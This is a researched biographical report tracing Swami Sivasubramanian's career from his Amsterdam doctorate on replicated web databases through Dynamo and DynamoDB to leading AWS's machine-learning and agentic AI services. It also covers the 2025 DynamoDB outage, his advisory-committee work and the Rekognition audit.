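# Swami Sivasubramanian: a career from distributed-systems research to agentic AI at Amazon Web Services

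## What did Swami Sivasubramanian study before he worked at Amazon?

Swami Sivasubramanian is a computer scientist who runs the agentic AI business of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing power and software over the internet. His teams build AI agents, software in which an AI model plans and uses tools to act with limited human direction. In July 2026, AWS expanded his role to include "emerging technologies".

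Sivasubramanian studied distributed systems as a doctoral student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. A distributed system is a group of networked computers that together provide one service, which must keep working when some of the computers fail. He wanted to know how a website that generates a new page for every visitor can stay fast as the number of visitors grows.

### Why a busy website slows down

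A website of this kind is a web application with several layers, or tiers. A web server receives the visitor's request. Application code then works out what the page should contain by querying a database of prices, stock levels and customer records. A single page may need several queries.

The application code is the easy part to scale. *Scalable Hosting of Web Applications* (Pierre, Zhou and colleagues, 2009) points out that this code holds no lasting data. An operator can therefore run it on ten machines and send each request to any of them. The database is harder to scale because every machine that answers queries needs the data.

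Engineers have two standard remedies, replication and caching. Replication keeps copies of the same data on several machines. Caching stores the answer to a request so that the next identical request does not repeat the work. Either can put data closer to the visitor, which matters when a round trip to a distant database takes longer than the query itself. Copies can also improve availability, the share of requests that a system answers successfully and in time, because one machine can take over for another.

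When data is copied across several servers, a change to one copy can leave the others out of date. Suppose a customer in Tokyo buys the last copy of a book while a customer in Amsterdam is looking at the same page on another server. Under strong consistency, every read returns the latest completed write, so the Amsterdam page must show the book as sold out. The servers have to coordinate before they answer, which takes time and can block everyone if one server is unreachable. Eventual consistency guarantees only that all copies will agree once updates have had time to spread. The Amsterdam page loads quickly, but it may briefly show the book as available.

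Updates also limit how much capacity replication can add. With N full copies of a database, each server handles 1/N of the reads but all of the updates. If updates make up a tenth of the total work, ten servers can do only about 5.3 times the work of one, and no number of servers can do more than ten times as much.

### GlobeCBC, GlobeDB and GlobeTP

Sivasubramanian's thesis, *Scalable hosting of web applications*, presents several systems that address this problem at different tiers. Maarten van Steen supervised it, with Guillaume Pierre as co-supervisor.

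GlobeCBC is a cache that sits in front of the database. It stores each query result separately instead of merging results into a partial copy of the database, which keeps it fast and simple. Caches of this type rely on query templates, which are queries with blanks, such as "the price of the book with number __". The programmer lists which update templates conflict with which read templates, and an update then clears the conflicting results from the cache.

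Caching helps more when people ask for the same things. In *GlobeTP*, Groothuyse, Sivasubramanian and Pierre (2007) tested GlobeCBC on two standard benchmarks: TPC-W, which imitates an online bookshop, and RUBBoS, which imitates a discussion site like Slashdot. With the cache limited to about 5% of the database's size, it answered 48% of the discussion site's queries but only 18% of the bookshop's, because readers of a news forum mostly want the latest stories, while book buyers want many different books. The bookshop figure is probably an underestimate, since TPC-W's simulated customers make the same requests less often than real shoppers do.

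*GlobeDB* (Sivasubramanian, Alonso and colleagues, 2005) copies the data itself, at the level of individual database records, to "edge" servers spread around the internet. Customers in one region use some records heavily and hardly touch others, so copying every record to every server wastes traffic on updates that nobody nearby will read. GlobeDB therefore counts how often each edge server reads and writes each record, groups records whose patterns have a correlation of at least 0.95, and places copies group by group.

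That decision rests on a cost function:

cost = α × read delay + β × write delay + γ × update traffic

The administrator sets the three weights, and the system looks for the placement with the lowest cost. Checking every option is impractical because m servers allow 2^m × m arrangements for each group, or about 21 million for twenty servers. GlobeDB instead tries three rules, under which a server gets a copy if it generates at least 5%, 10% or 15% of the requests for that group. It also makes the server that gives the lowest average write delay the group's master. All updates go to the master, which applies them in order and sends them to the other copies, so the copies are eventually consistent.

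The team ran the bookshop benchmark on three edge servers, with an artificial delay of 100 milliseconds on the links between distant machines. GlobeDB cut response times by a factor of four compared with systems that used a single central database, and cut update traffic by a factor of six compared with full replication. It handled 16.9 requests a second, about two more than full replication. A system that copied only the application code to the edge handled 7.9 requests a second. Its pages took longer to arrive than those of a fully centralized site because each page required several database queries, all of which had to cross the slow link.

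Some of GlobeDB's lead over full replication came from how the team set up the comparison. The fully replicated system sent every update to a distant central server, while GlobeDB could often write to a nearby master. The simulated customers also suited GlobeDB's design, because each of the three groups began its visits in its own part of the catalogue. In an earlier study, Sivasubramanian and his co-authors had found that the approach also worked well in simulations of other access patterns.

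The design had firmer limits. GlobeDB could answer a query locally only if the query was for a single identifiable record, which covered about 80% of accesses to the book and customer tables. All other queries went to an origin server with a full copy of the data. Each transaction could change only one record, so an application could not reduce the stock and charge the customer in one indivisible step. Sivasubramanian and colleagues also built the prototype on the assumption that servers and networks never fail. They acknowledged that an unreachable master could leave the data inconsistent, and left the problem to later work. A shop with real customers has to handle such failures, and they were a central concern in the design of Dynamo, the Amazon data store he later helped build.

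The origin server was also a bottleneck, because one machine has to keep the whole database up to date no matter how many edge servers an operator adds. GlobeTP, whose first author was Tobias Groothuyse, removes the need for that machine. It works inside a single data centre and divides the database by table, so an update to the table of books goes only to the servers that hold that table.

Some queries need several tables. A search by title and author, for example, needs the book and author tables on the same server. GlobeTP uses the application's list of query templates to determine which tables must stay together; the bookshop had only 30 templates. It measures how long each template takes to run, spreads the tables evenly over the servers, and then repeatedly moves or copies tables from the busiest server to others to reduce its load. This finds a reasonable arrangement in seconds, whereas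 an exhaustive search would take days. A router sends each read to a server with the right tables and each update to every server that holds the affected table.

Groothuyse and colleagues measured how many simulated customers the database could serve while answering 90% of queries within 100 milliseconds. For the bookshop, four fully replicated servers handled 200 customers, and adding servers did not help because updates alone saturated each machine. GlobeTP handled 450 customers on the same four servers. For the discussion site, it raised the number from 150 to 210. The researchers reported an overall improvement of 57% to 150%. With four servers, the gains were 125% for the bookshop and 40% for the discussion site; the larger gains came from tests with eight servers. Adding one GlobeCBC cache raised the totals to 600 for the bookshop and 330 for the discussion site.

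GlobeTP also has limits. An application whose queries link all its tables gains nothing from dividing them, and even in the best case the gain cannot exceed the number of tables. After the thesis, Pierre and other colleagues split data by column to get around this.

### Choosing the right mix

Sivasubramanian drew a general conclusion from these systems: "there exists no elixir technique" that performs best for every web application. In the benchmarks, dividing the tables more than doubled the bookshop's capacity on four servers, while the discussion site, where fewer than 1% of queries were updates, gained more from the cache. The best routing method also differed. Sending queries to each server in turn worked best for the bookshop, whose queries all took roughly the same amount of work. The work per query on the discussion site varied by a factor of a thousand, and the router did better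 when it first estimated the load on each server.

If no technique always wins, an operator needs some way to choose, and visitors care only about the total wait. The last part of the thesis therefore offers a mathematical model of the whole chain of tiers. It predicts the end-to-end response time of a configuration, so that the operator can look for the one that meets a target with the fewest machines. Pierre and colleagues give the mean response time in a form equivalent to this:

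E(S) = p₀c₀ + (1 − p₀) × [ (M + 1) × s₀/(1 − ρ₀) + Σ Tᵢ × ( pᵢcᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × sᵢ/(1 − ρᵢ) ) ]

Here p is the share of requests that a cache can answer, and c is the time it takes to answer one. An otherwise idle server needs time s for a piece of work, and ρ is the fraction of the time the server is busy. The subscript 0 marks the application tier, and Tᵢ is the average number of calls to each database or other service i behind it. M is the total number of calls. The application server works before, between and after these calls, which makes M + 1 pieces of work. Most of the behaviour comes from the term 1/(1 − ρ). A server that is busy half the time takes twice as long as an idle one, and one that is busy 90% of the time takes ten times as long.

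An invented example shows how the model works. A shop's website serves ten pages a second without a front cache, and the shop wants an average response time of 250 milliseconds. Each page makes four database reads, so the application server works on it five times, for 10 milliseconds each, and is busy half the time. Each read takes 15 milliseconds of database work, so reads keep the database busy 60% of the time. Updates from a separate stock system take up another 20%. The shop can afford one more machine, either a second database server with a full copy of the data or a cache that answers in 2 milliseconds.

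| Machine added | Application server | Database and cache | Whole page |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms |
| Second application server | 67 ms | 300 ms | 367 ms |
| Second database server | 100 ms | 120 ms | 220 ms |
| Query cache, 18% of reads answered | 100 ms | 161 ms | 261 ms |
| Query cache, 48% of reads answered | 100 ms | 68 ms | 168 ms |

Only the second database server meets the target at the bookshop's hit rate of 18%, but the cache is a much better purchase at the discussion site's 48%.

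Pierre and colleagues turned the model into an automatic procedure. When the response time exceeds the agreed limit, the system calculates how much one extra server would help at each tier and adds it where the gain is largest. It removes servers in a similar way when traffic falls. In one test with rising load, the system started with one application server and one database server, then added a query cache, and then a second database server. The weak point is the hit rate, which the operator has to estimate before the new cache exists. The table shows that the choice of which server to add can depend entirely on this rate.

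A site with a mean response time of 250 milliseconds may still keep some visitors waiting for seconds. In *Modeling and Predicting End-to-End Response Times in Multi-tier Internet Applications*, Bhulai, Sivasubramanian and colleagues argued that this variability strongly affects how fast a site feels to users. They derived an exact formula for the mean response time and an approximate one for the variance, and checked the underlying model against data from two large internet applications.

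### From Amsterdam to Amazon

Sivasubramanian joined Amazon as a research engineer intern in 2005, while he was still working on his doctorate, and received the degree in 2006, according to *Amazon’s DynamoDB* (2022), an Amazon Science interview with him. He then became a research engineer at the company, though the interview gives no starting date for the full-time post. Some press profiles wrongly place the end of his doctorate before his arrival in 2005. The mistake is understandable, because his official Amazon biography, *Swami Sivasubramanian, Vice President of Agentic AI, AWS*, counts his time there from 2005 and omits the internship. Some academic bibliographies add to the confusion by dating the thesis to 2007.

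Sivasubramanian got the internship through Werner Vogels, long Amazon's chief technology officer, whom he met at a conference. According to AWS's *Four lessons on customer-obsessed innovation from Amazon’s CTO* (2024), Vogels told him that the company was about to do something very big. Amazon was "not a default choice for PhD students" in 2005, Sivasubramanian recalled in an interview that Amazon published, but Vogels persuaded him by explaining how hard the company's computing problems were.

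## What did he contribute to Dynamo and DynamoDB?

Sivasubramanian worked on two Amazon databases, Dynamo and DynamoDB. Dynamo is a key-value store, a database that saves and fetches each item by a single key. Amazon used it only for its own services. DynamoDB is a different system, which AWS has sold to the public since January 2012.

### The intern's question

Sivasubramanian told Amazon Science that Dynamo began with a database failure while he was an intern. At the peak of the holiday season, the shop's relational database ran into deadlocks, in which transactions wait for one another to finish and none can. A relational database stores data in linked tables and can answer complicated queries across them. Engineers wrote a "correction of errors", Amazon's standard review after an outage, and Sivasubramanian asked why they were using a relational database at all. He argued that the work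 in question needed neither complex queries nor strict guarantees about transactions.

Amazon's usage figures supported him. Vogels wrote in All Things Distributed's *A Decade of Dynamo* (2017) that about 70% of database operations fetched a single row by its key, and another 20% fetched several rows from one table. But Vogels credits "a small group of distributed systems experts" and does not mention an intern. Sivasubramanian also used the plural in SiliconANGLE's *DynamoDB's co-creator reflects on the database's birthday* (2022), recalling that "we asked ourselves" the question.

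The dates also conflict. AWS's *Happy 10th Birthday, DynamoDB!* (2022) places the outages in the 2004 holiday season and Sivasubramanian's question in the review that followed, but his internship was in 2005. The review may still have been going on when he arrived, or he may be remembering another failure at the end of 2005. That later date is hard to reconcile with the Dynamo paper, which Vogels posted on his blog, All Things Distributed, as *Amazon's Dynamo* (2007). One passage mentions two years of use by many Amazon services, which would mean that Dynamo was already running in 2005, though another mentions only one year. Sivasubramanian may well have asked the question, but the claim that it led Amazon to Dynamo rests on recollections published some seventeen years later.

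His share of the work is equally hard to determine. The paper lists its nine authors alphabetically, except for Vogels, who comes last, so the order doesn't show who did what. The nine thank another engineer, Pat Helland, for contributing to the initial design, and Peter Vosshall presented the paper at the conference. None of these accounts identifies the parts that Sivasubramanian designed or wrote. He did have a say in when to publish. He told Amazon Science that he and Vogels felt strongly that Dynamo should run in production first, so that the paper could report on experience as well as design.

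### How Dynamo stores data

Amazon wanted a shopping cart that would accept changes even while disks, networks or whole data centres were failing. Unlike GlobeDB, Dynamo has no master, so any of several servers can accept an update, and the system resolves conflicting updates later.

Dynamo decides where to store each item using consistent hashing. A hash function turns the item's key into a 128-bit number, which marks a point on a ring. Each server has many positions on the same ring. The first server clockwise from the item's point stores one copy and sends copies to the next N − 1 servers, making N in total. Most Amazon services set N to 3 and spread the copies over several data centres. When a server joins or leaves, only its neighbours on the ring have to move data. Because each server has many positions, many others share its work if it fails.

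Two more numbers control reading and writing. A write succeeds once W servers have stored it, and a read returns once R servers have answered. If

R + W > N

then the servers that answer a read must include at least one that stored the latest write. Take the common setting of N = 3, R = 2 and W = 2, with copies on servers A, B and C. If A and B confirm a new version, a read that hears from B and C will get that version from B. With R = 1 and W = 1, the read might hear only from C and return old data.

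Each service could choose how many copies had to answer a read (R) or a write (W). A product catalogue, which is read far more often than it is changed, might use R = 1 and W = N, which makes reads fast but requires every copy to answer a write. With W = 1, Dynamo accepts a write if a single server can store it, at the risk of losing the data if that server fails before the others have a copy.

Reads and writes are guaranteed to overlap only if both use the same N servers, but Dynamo's "sloppy quorum" uses the first N healthy servers it can reach. If A is down, server D stores A's copy with a hint that it belongs to A, and delivers it when A returns. This "hinted handoff" keeps the cart working, but a read can miss the latest write. For example, if a network fault separates A, D and E from B and C, a write can succeed on A and D while a read on the other side gets an old version from B and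 C. Dynamo is therefore only eventually consistent, even when R + W > N.

A substitute server may also fail before it can hand its copy back, so servers compare summaries of their data in the background. These summaries, called Merkle trees, are hashes of hashes. If the top hashes match, so does all the data below them. Otherwise, the servers follow the mismatched hashes down to the items that differ.

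### Why deleted items can return

When two servers change the same item separately, Dynamo uses vector clocks to determine whether one version replaces the other or both contain something new. A vector clock is a list of servers with a count of the updates each has handled for that item. If no count in one version's clock exceeds the corresponding count in the other's, that version is an ancestor of the other and Dynamo can discard it. If each clock has a higher count for at least one server, the versions conflict.

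The example in the Dynamo paper has five versions of an object, D1 to D5, handled by servers Sx, Sy and Sz. The cart contents below were invented for this report.

| Version | Server | Based on | Vector clock | Cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Sx | nothing | (Sx, 1) | book |
| D2 | Sx | D1 | (Sx, 2) | book, lamp |
| D3 | Sy | D2 | (Sx, 2), (Sy, 1) | book |
| D4 | Sz | D2 | (Sx, 2), (Sz, 1) | book, lamp, pen |
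| D5 | Sx | D3 and D4 | (Sx, 3), (Sy, 1), (Sz, 1) | book, lamp, pen |

D2 replaces D1 because its count for Sx is higher and there are no other counts to compare. The customer then uses a laptop to remove the lamp, which produces D3. The customer also adds a pen from a phone connected to a server that has only D2, which produces D4. D3 has an update from Sy that D4 lacks, and D4 has one from Sz that D3 lacks, so neither replaces the other. At the next read, Dynamo returns both and leaves the shopping cart program to merge them.

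The program has two versions of the customer's cart, one with a book and the other with a book, a lamp and a pen. The versions don't show whether the customer removed the lamp from the first or added it to the second. Amazon required that the shop never lose an addition, so the program keeps every item in either version. This preserves the pen the customer added but also brings back the lamp they removed.

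### How it performed

Conflicts of this kind were rare. According to All Things Distributed, 99.94% of the shopping cart service's requests over 24 hours returned exactly one version. The published shares for two, three and four versions add up to only about 0.001%, which leaves roughly 0.06% of requests unexplained, so at least one figure is probably a misprint. Even if all the unexplained requests involved conflicts, fewer than one request in a thousand would have had one. Automated programs writing to the same item at the same time caused more conflicts than failures did.

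Amazon set its speed targets for the slowest requests rather than the average because it wanted every customer to have a good experience. Building one page could involve more than 150 services, and one slow service could delay the whole page. Services that used Dynamo typically required 99.9% of reads and writes to finish within 300 milliseconds. During the peak shopping season in December 2006, 99.9% finished within around 200 milliseconds, about ten times the average response time. Some services wanted faster responses and let servers hold new data in memory before writing it to disk. This cut the slowest response times by a factor of five at peak, but a crash could erase data still in memory. Dynamo reduced that risk by having one of the servers storing each item write it to disk immediately.

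Applications using Dynamo received successful responses without timeouts for 99.9995% of their requests, and Amazon had recorded no data loss. The company withheld request rates and outage lengths for business reasons, and the paper has no comparable figures for the databases Dynamo replaced. The results show that an eventually consistent data store could support a very large online retailer, but not how much more reliable it was than those databases.

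Other companies built their own versions of Dynamo, and Vogels credits the paper with helping to create the category of "NoSQL" databases, which give up some features of relational databases to spread over many machines. The paper won a test of time award ten years after publication.

### From Dynamo to DynamoDB

Many Amazon engineers nevertheless avoided Dynamo, because each team had to install, configure and repair its own copy and become expert in how the database worked. *Amazon DynamoDB* (Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022), a paper with Sivasubramanian among its 15 authors, reports that engineers often preferred SimpleDB, an AWS database, even when Dynamo suited their application better. SimpleDB tables could hold only 10 gigabytes, and response times were unpredictable because every write also had to update an index of all the table's attributes. But SimpleDB was a managed service,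 meaning that AWS ran, repaired and scaled the software for its users.

Customers wanted the same combination of scale and convenience. Sivasubramanian recalls a meeting at which Don MacAskill, head of the photo-sharing company SmugMug, asked AWS's senior executives why he could not have Dynamo as an external service. Amazon could hardly have offered Dynamo as it was, because the system did not check who was making a request. Its designers had assumed that everyone on the network was trustworthy.

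DynamoDB lets customers create a table while AWS manages the servers. Sivasubramanian has described it as exposing several of Dynamo's components through simple controls. The 2022 paper he co-wrote suggests a sharper break, stating that DynamoDB kept "most of the name" of Dynamo but "little of its architecture".

The biggest change is that DynamoDB returns to having one server in charge of each piece of data. It divides each table into partitions and keeps three copies of every partition in separate groups of data centres. Amazon Science's *Lessons learned from 10 years of DynamoDB* explains that the copies must not share a power supply, for example, so that one fault cannot take out all three. The servers that hold the copies use Multi-Paxos, a procedure for agreeing on a leader and on the order of changes even if some servers fail. Only the leader accepts writes. It sends each change to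 the other copies and confirms it to the customer once two of the three have saved it in their logs.

Because all writes go through one leader, a cart cannot split into two conflicting versions within a region, and a deleted item does not reappear. A customer who needs strong consistency reads from the leader, while one who can accept slightly old data may read from any copy. When a leader fails, its successor must wait for the old leader's term to run out, usually a couple of seconds, before it can accept writes.

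Dynamo's designers argued that databases with strong guarantees tended to have poor availability. In *Dynamo, DynamoDB, and Aurora DSQL*, the AWS database engineer Marc Brooker writes that this was true in the mid-2000s but no longer is. Faster storage, better networks and a better understanding of replication allow DynamoDB to offer strong consistency and still respond faster than Dynamo did. Brooker has a stake in AWS's newer products, but he is criticizing a paper by friends and long-time colleagues, and the 2022 description of DynamoDB's design supports him.

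Sivasubramanian's personal contribution to DynamoDB is no clearer than his contribution to Dynamo. Amazon Science calls him a "key contributor" to its development, and SiliconANGLE calls him its co-creator. The 2022 paper again lists its authors alphabetically, and thanks 18 other people for contributing to the system. His management role is better documented. By January 2022 he was the AWS vice president in charge of databases, analytics and machine learning, which made him responsible for both the business and the engineering of DynamoDB.

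### Hot partitions

DynamoDB's early customers had to decide in advance how much traffic a table should handle. They bought write capacity in units, each allowing one write per second of an item up to 1 kilobyte. Elhemali and colleagues give the example of a table with 3,200 units. If one partition can take at most 1,000, DynamoDB creates four partitions and allots 800 units to each.

That works if traffic spreads evenly. But suppose a few popular products bring 950 writes a second to one partition while the other three receive 100 each. The table receives 1,250 writes a second, well below the 3,200 its owner has paid for, yet the "hot" partition rejects 150 of them. Growth could make this worse, because when a partition became too large, DynamoDB split it and gave each half 400 units, even if all the popular products were in the same half. Customers protected themselves by buying capacity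 they did not otherwise need.

AWS first let partitions save up to 300 seconds' worth of unused capacity for short bursts. It then added a mechanism that raised a hot partition's allowance. This eliminated more than 99.99% of the rejections caused by uneven traffic, but it took effect only after the partition had begun rejecting requests. The more lasting remedy was to apply the limit to the whole table. A central service now tracks each table's total use and issues permits to the machines that route requests. In the example, the hot partition can take all 950 writes, because the table is below 3,200 and the partition is below 1,000. If traffic keeps growing, DynamoDB splits the partition at a point based on which items people are using, although this cannot help if all the traffic goes to a single item.

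DynamoDB's peak load during Amazon's Prime Day sale more than doubled between 2021 and 2026. During the 66-hour sale in 2021, Amazon's own systems sent it up to 89.2 million requests a second. The peak was 151 million in 2025, according to AWS (2025). Mitchell (2026), in *AWS reveals Prime Day 2026's vast infrastructure load*, gives AWS's figure for 2026 as 192 million, with more than 59 trillion requests over four days.

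### The outage of October 2025

Many other AWS services keep their own data in DynamoDB, so a failure there can spread widely. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer find the database because of a fault in its Domain Name System (DNS) records, which translate a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. One program, the Planner, regularly drew up a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently to put the latest list into effect, so that the system could survive the loss of any one of them. That night, the following happened:

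1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
4. The second Enactor, which was clearing away old plans, deleted the one that had just come into force. This removed every address for the service.

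The deletion also left the automation unable to apply further plans, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. DynamoDB lets customers guard against this type of error by attaching a condition to a write. The database then checks the condition and makes the change in one indivisible step. The Enactor made its check and its change in separate steps, and the situation changed in between.

Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40 a.m., but the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. The system that manages AWS's physical servers relied on DynamoDB to check them regularly. When the database came back, so many servers needed checking at once that the checks timed out faster than the system could complete them. New virtual machines failed to start, and a backlog of network settings later disrupted the services that distribute traffic. AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until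 it could fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans.

Sivasubramanian moved to agentic AI in March 2025, seven months before the outage. AWS called the defect "latent" but did not say when it entered the software, so it could date from his time running the database business or from after he left.

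## How did a database engineer come to run Amazon's AI services?

Sivasubramanian moved into machine learning in about 2017, after running DynamoDB and several other AWS data services. Machine learning software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. DynamoDB had let customers use a database without operating it themselves, and AWS now wanted to sell machine learning as a managed service too.

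Sources differ on his titles in these years. Stackforce's *Swami Sivasubramanian*, a profile that appears to copy his own career listing, lists him as head of Amazon AI from January 2017 to January 2022. Lev8 Media's *Swami Sivasubramanian* gives his title from January 2022 as "VP, AI and Data". But Amazon Science's *Swami Sivasubramanian named to National AI Advisory Committee*, a notice from spring 2022, still calls him vice president of database, analytics, and machine learning. The table therefore relies on documents from the time where they exist.

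| Title | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Vice President, Amazon AI | January 2017 to January 2022, according to the later career profile |
| Vice president of database, analytics, and machine learning | Appointment notice, April 2022 |
| Vice President of Data and Machine Learning | His own blog post, April 2023 |
| Vice president of Data and AI | Amazon announcement, September 2023 |
| Vice President of AI and Data | Press interview, November 2024 |

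The 2023 titles probably describe much the same job, since his April post put him in charge of all AWS database, analytics and AI services. He joined Amazon's senior leadership team that September, according to Amazon, and held the AI and data post until March 2025.

### SageMaker

AWS launched SageMaker, its main machine-learning service, in November 2017. Until then, a company that wanted its own model had to set up most of the infrastructure itself. Its engineers found computers with suitable processors, installed compatible versions of the software, and copied the data to each machine. If one computer was too slow, they wrote code to divide the work among several. They then turned the finished model into a web service, with spare servers for busy periods and breakdowns.

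In a 2023 post for AWS, Sivasubramanian wrote that the company tries to take such technologies "out of the realm of research and experiments" and beyond a few startups and rich technology firms. Amazon's biography calls him the "driving force" behind SageMaker, which credits him with leading the project but doesn't show that he designed its algorithms.

Take an invented example, an online shop that wants to predict which orders customers will send back:

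1. **Preparing the data.** The shop keeps records of two million past orders in AWS's file storage. SageMaker starts a rented machine and runs the shop's script, which removes duplicates, turns product categories into numbers, and labels each order "returned" or "kept". The script sets aside the newest 400,000 orders for testing.
2. **Training the model.** The shop chooses a learning program, its settings and four machines. SageMaker starts the machines and gives them the other 1.6 million orders. The program makes predictions, measures its errors, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce them, over and over. After half an hour, SageMaker saves the model and shuts down the machines. The shop pays for two machine-hours.
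3. **Answering requests.** The shop tests the model on the orders it set aside, and then has SageMaker host it on two machines behind one web address, called an endpoint. At each checkout, the shop's website sends the order details to the endpoint and receives a prediction, such as a 32% chance of a return. SageMaker can add machines when traffic rises and replace those that fail.

The two hosting machines run for a total of 1,440 machine-hours in a 30-day month, compared with two machine-hours for training. Sivasubramanian expected large AI models to follow the same pattern. He wrote in 2023 that most of the money still went into training them, but that running them would eventually cost more. AWS could use that forecast to sell Inferentia, a chip it had designed for running models.

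SageMaker operates the machines, but the customer still has to choose sensible data. If the shop's records include refund dates, the model will learn that orders with a refund date are returned. It will score almost perfectly in the test but be useless at checkout, when no refund has happened yet. SageMaker can complete all three steps without reporting an error.

### Bedrock and Amazon Q

By 2023, many customers wanted to use foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, but few could afford to train one. On April 13 of that year, Sivasubramanian announced Bedrock, a managed service that rents out such models. He wrote that the largest models had grown 1,600-fold since 2019, from 330 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to more than 500 billion. His starting figure was too low, because OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion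 parameters. That makes the growth closer to 330-fold.

With Bedrock, a customer's program sends AWS a request and the name of a model. AWS runs the model on its own machines and returns the answer. The first models came from AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Stability AI and Amazon, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Is Now Generally Available* (2023) also listed Cohere that autumn. Switching to another company's model initially meant changing the request format as well as the name, until AWS introduced a common format in 2024. Instructions that work well with one model may still work badly with another.

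Sivasubramanian said AWS offered several models mainly because each had different strengths and the field was changing so fast that he expected new designs to appear. Customers could adapt some models to their own needs with as few as 20 labelled examples. Bedrock would train a private copy for the customer, and AWS promised not to use the customer's data to train the original.

AWS had commercial reasons too. Its own Titan models were new, and only a few customers had tried them. In November 2024, SiliconANGLE's *Inside the AI revolution* still described the company as scrambling for attention against Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. By selling access to other companies' models, AWS could earn money from the AI boom without having the best model itself.

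Amazon Q, which AWS announced in November 2023, is a ready-made assistant built on Bedrock. An employee can ask a question in ordinary language, and Q searches the company's documents for relevant passages and gives them to a model along with the question. A version for programmers writes and updates code. It later absorbed CodeWhisperer, an earlier AWS coding assistant. In a test that Sivasubramanian reported in 2023, people using CodeWhisperer finished tasks 57% faster on average than people without it.

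He made much larger claims for Q, telling SiliconANGLE that it had saved Amazon 4,500 developer-years and $250 million by helping to upgrade old Java software. The developer-years figure is an estimate because it depends on how long the upgrades would have taken by hand, and the interview doesn't include Amazon's method for calculating that. Java upgrades are also unusually repetitive, so the saving is a poor guide to what Q could do for programming in general.

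### What he said about responsible AI

In his product announcements, Sivasubramanian presented responsible AI largely as a set of features. In his Bedrock post, he wrote that AWS removed harmful material from the Titan models' training data, and that the models rejected inappropriate requests and filtered their own answers. CodeWhisperer held back suggestions that might be biased and flagged code that resembled open-source software, so that programmers could check the licence. It also looked for security flaws with the help of automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to prove that a system obeys a stated rule in every case the proof covers.

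In a July 2023 keynote in New York, which protesters interrupted several times, Sivasubramanian predicted that generative AI would transform every industry and business, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches generative AI tools for developers* (2023).

By November 2024, he was putting more weight on accuracy. He told SiliconANGLE that "contextual grounding is key", meaning that an AI system's answers should rest on reliable source material. If an employee asks about parental leave and the model answers "16 weeks" when the staff handbook lists 12, a grounding check compares the answer with the handbook and can block it. Sivasubramanian said such guardrails "ensure" accurate answers, but the check can miss a mismatch, and it will pass a wrong answer that matches an outdated handbook.

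He also supported ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, calling it "foundational" in a post that appears in AWS's *Swami Sivasubramanian*. The standard asks an organization to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and correct problems. A certificate shows that a company has such a process but doesn't measure how often its models make mistakes.

### The national advisory committee

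Sivasubramanian served on the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from May 2022 to May 2025. He was one of 27 people from companies, universities and civil society whom the US Department of Commerce appointed to advise the president on AI. In a statement published by Analytics India Magazine, he said he wanted the country to lead in responsible AI, provide "inclusive employment and education opportunities" and protect civil rights. The statement is weak evidence of his own priorities, because it repeats almost word for word a comment that Alondra Nelson, then head of the White House science office, made in the department's announcement.

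The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Year 1 Report* (2023) recommended 24 actions. Sivasubramanian sat on the working groups for research and international cooperation, but not the one for trustworthy AI. The research proposals included a national pool of resources for AI researchers, an observatory to measure AI progress worldwide, and more study of how AI systems affect society. Internationally, the committee wanted other countries to adopt the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

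The report represents the committee's consensus, so none of these ideas can safely be attributed to Sivasubramanian. Several members added personal statements, but he did not. Four of them, including Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, criticized the report for paying too little attention to rights. They wanted Congress to pass privacy laws and the country to put civil and human rights ahead of "corporate concerns".

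In February 2024, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee considered three proposals to make federal law enforcement more open about its use of AI, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2024). Federal agencies had to publish lists of their AI systems, but could leave out common commercial products and sensitive law enforcement uses. The first proposal would have stopped agencies from using the commercial exception for law enforcement tools that affect people's rights or safety. The second would have limited the "sensitive" exception to cases where disclosure would seriously harm investigations or put people in danger. Sivasubramanian voted to approve both "with edits", as most members did, and so supported more disclosure about a kind of product that his own business sold. He was absent for the third vote, on publishing rules for the use of high-risk tools.

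The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee took a broader view of safety than Sivasubramanian did in his product announcements. Its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) argued that technical measures alone were probably not enough, because an AI system can work as designed and still do harm. It cited a finding that 86% of evaluations of generative AI covered what the system could do, rather than how people used it or how it affected society. The committee urged the new US AI Safety Institute to study both. Sivasubramanian was a member when a quorum approved the document, but he is not among its six named contributors.

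### The dispute over Rekognition

When Sivasubramanian ran Amazon's AI services, his portfolio included Rekognition, according to New Equipment Digest's undated biography, *Swami Sivasubramanian*. Rekognition is an AWS service that analyses images, including faces. One feature estimates characteristics such as a person's gender. Another compares two faces and scores how likely they are to belong to the same person. The user sets the minimum score that counts as a match, and a low minimum finds more genuine matches but also produces more false ones.

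In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with police mug shots. The software wrongly matched 28 of them (Fortune, 2020). The ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%. Amazon replied that police should use at least 95%, but the software still let them choose the lower setting. Representative Jimmy Gomez asked Amazon to justify this, and Biometric Update listed his question among those the company had not answered.

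The best-known audit of Rekognition tested its gender estimates on 1,270 photographs of politicians from African and European countries. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published the results in *Actionable Auditing* in January 2019. Rekognition got the gender wrong for 31.4% of darker-skinned women, 7.1% of lighter-skinned women, 1.3% of darker-skinned men and none of the lighter-skinned men.

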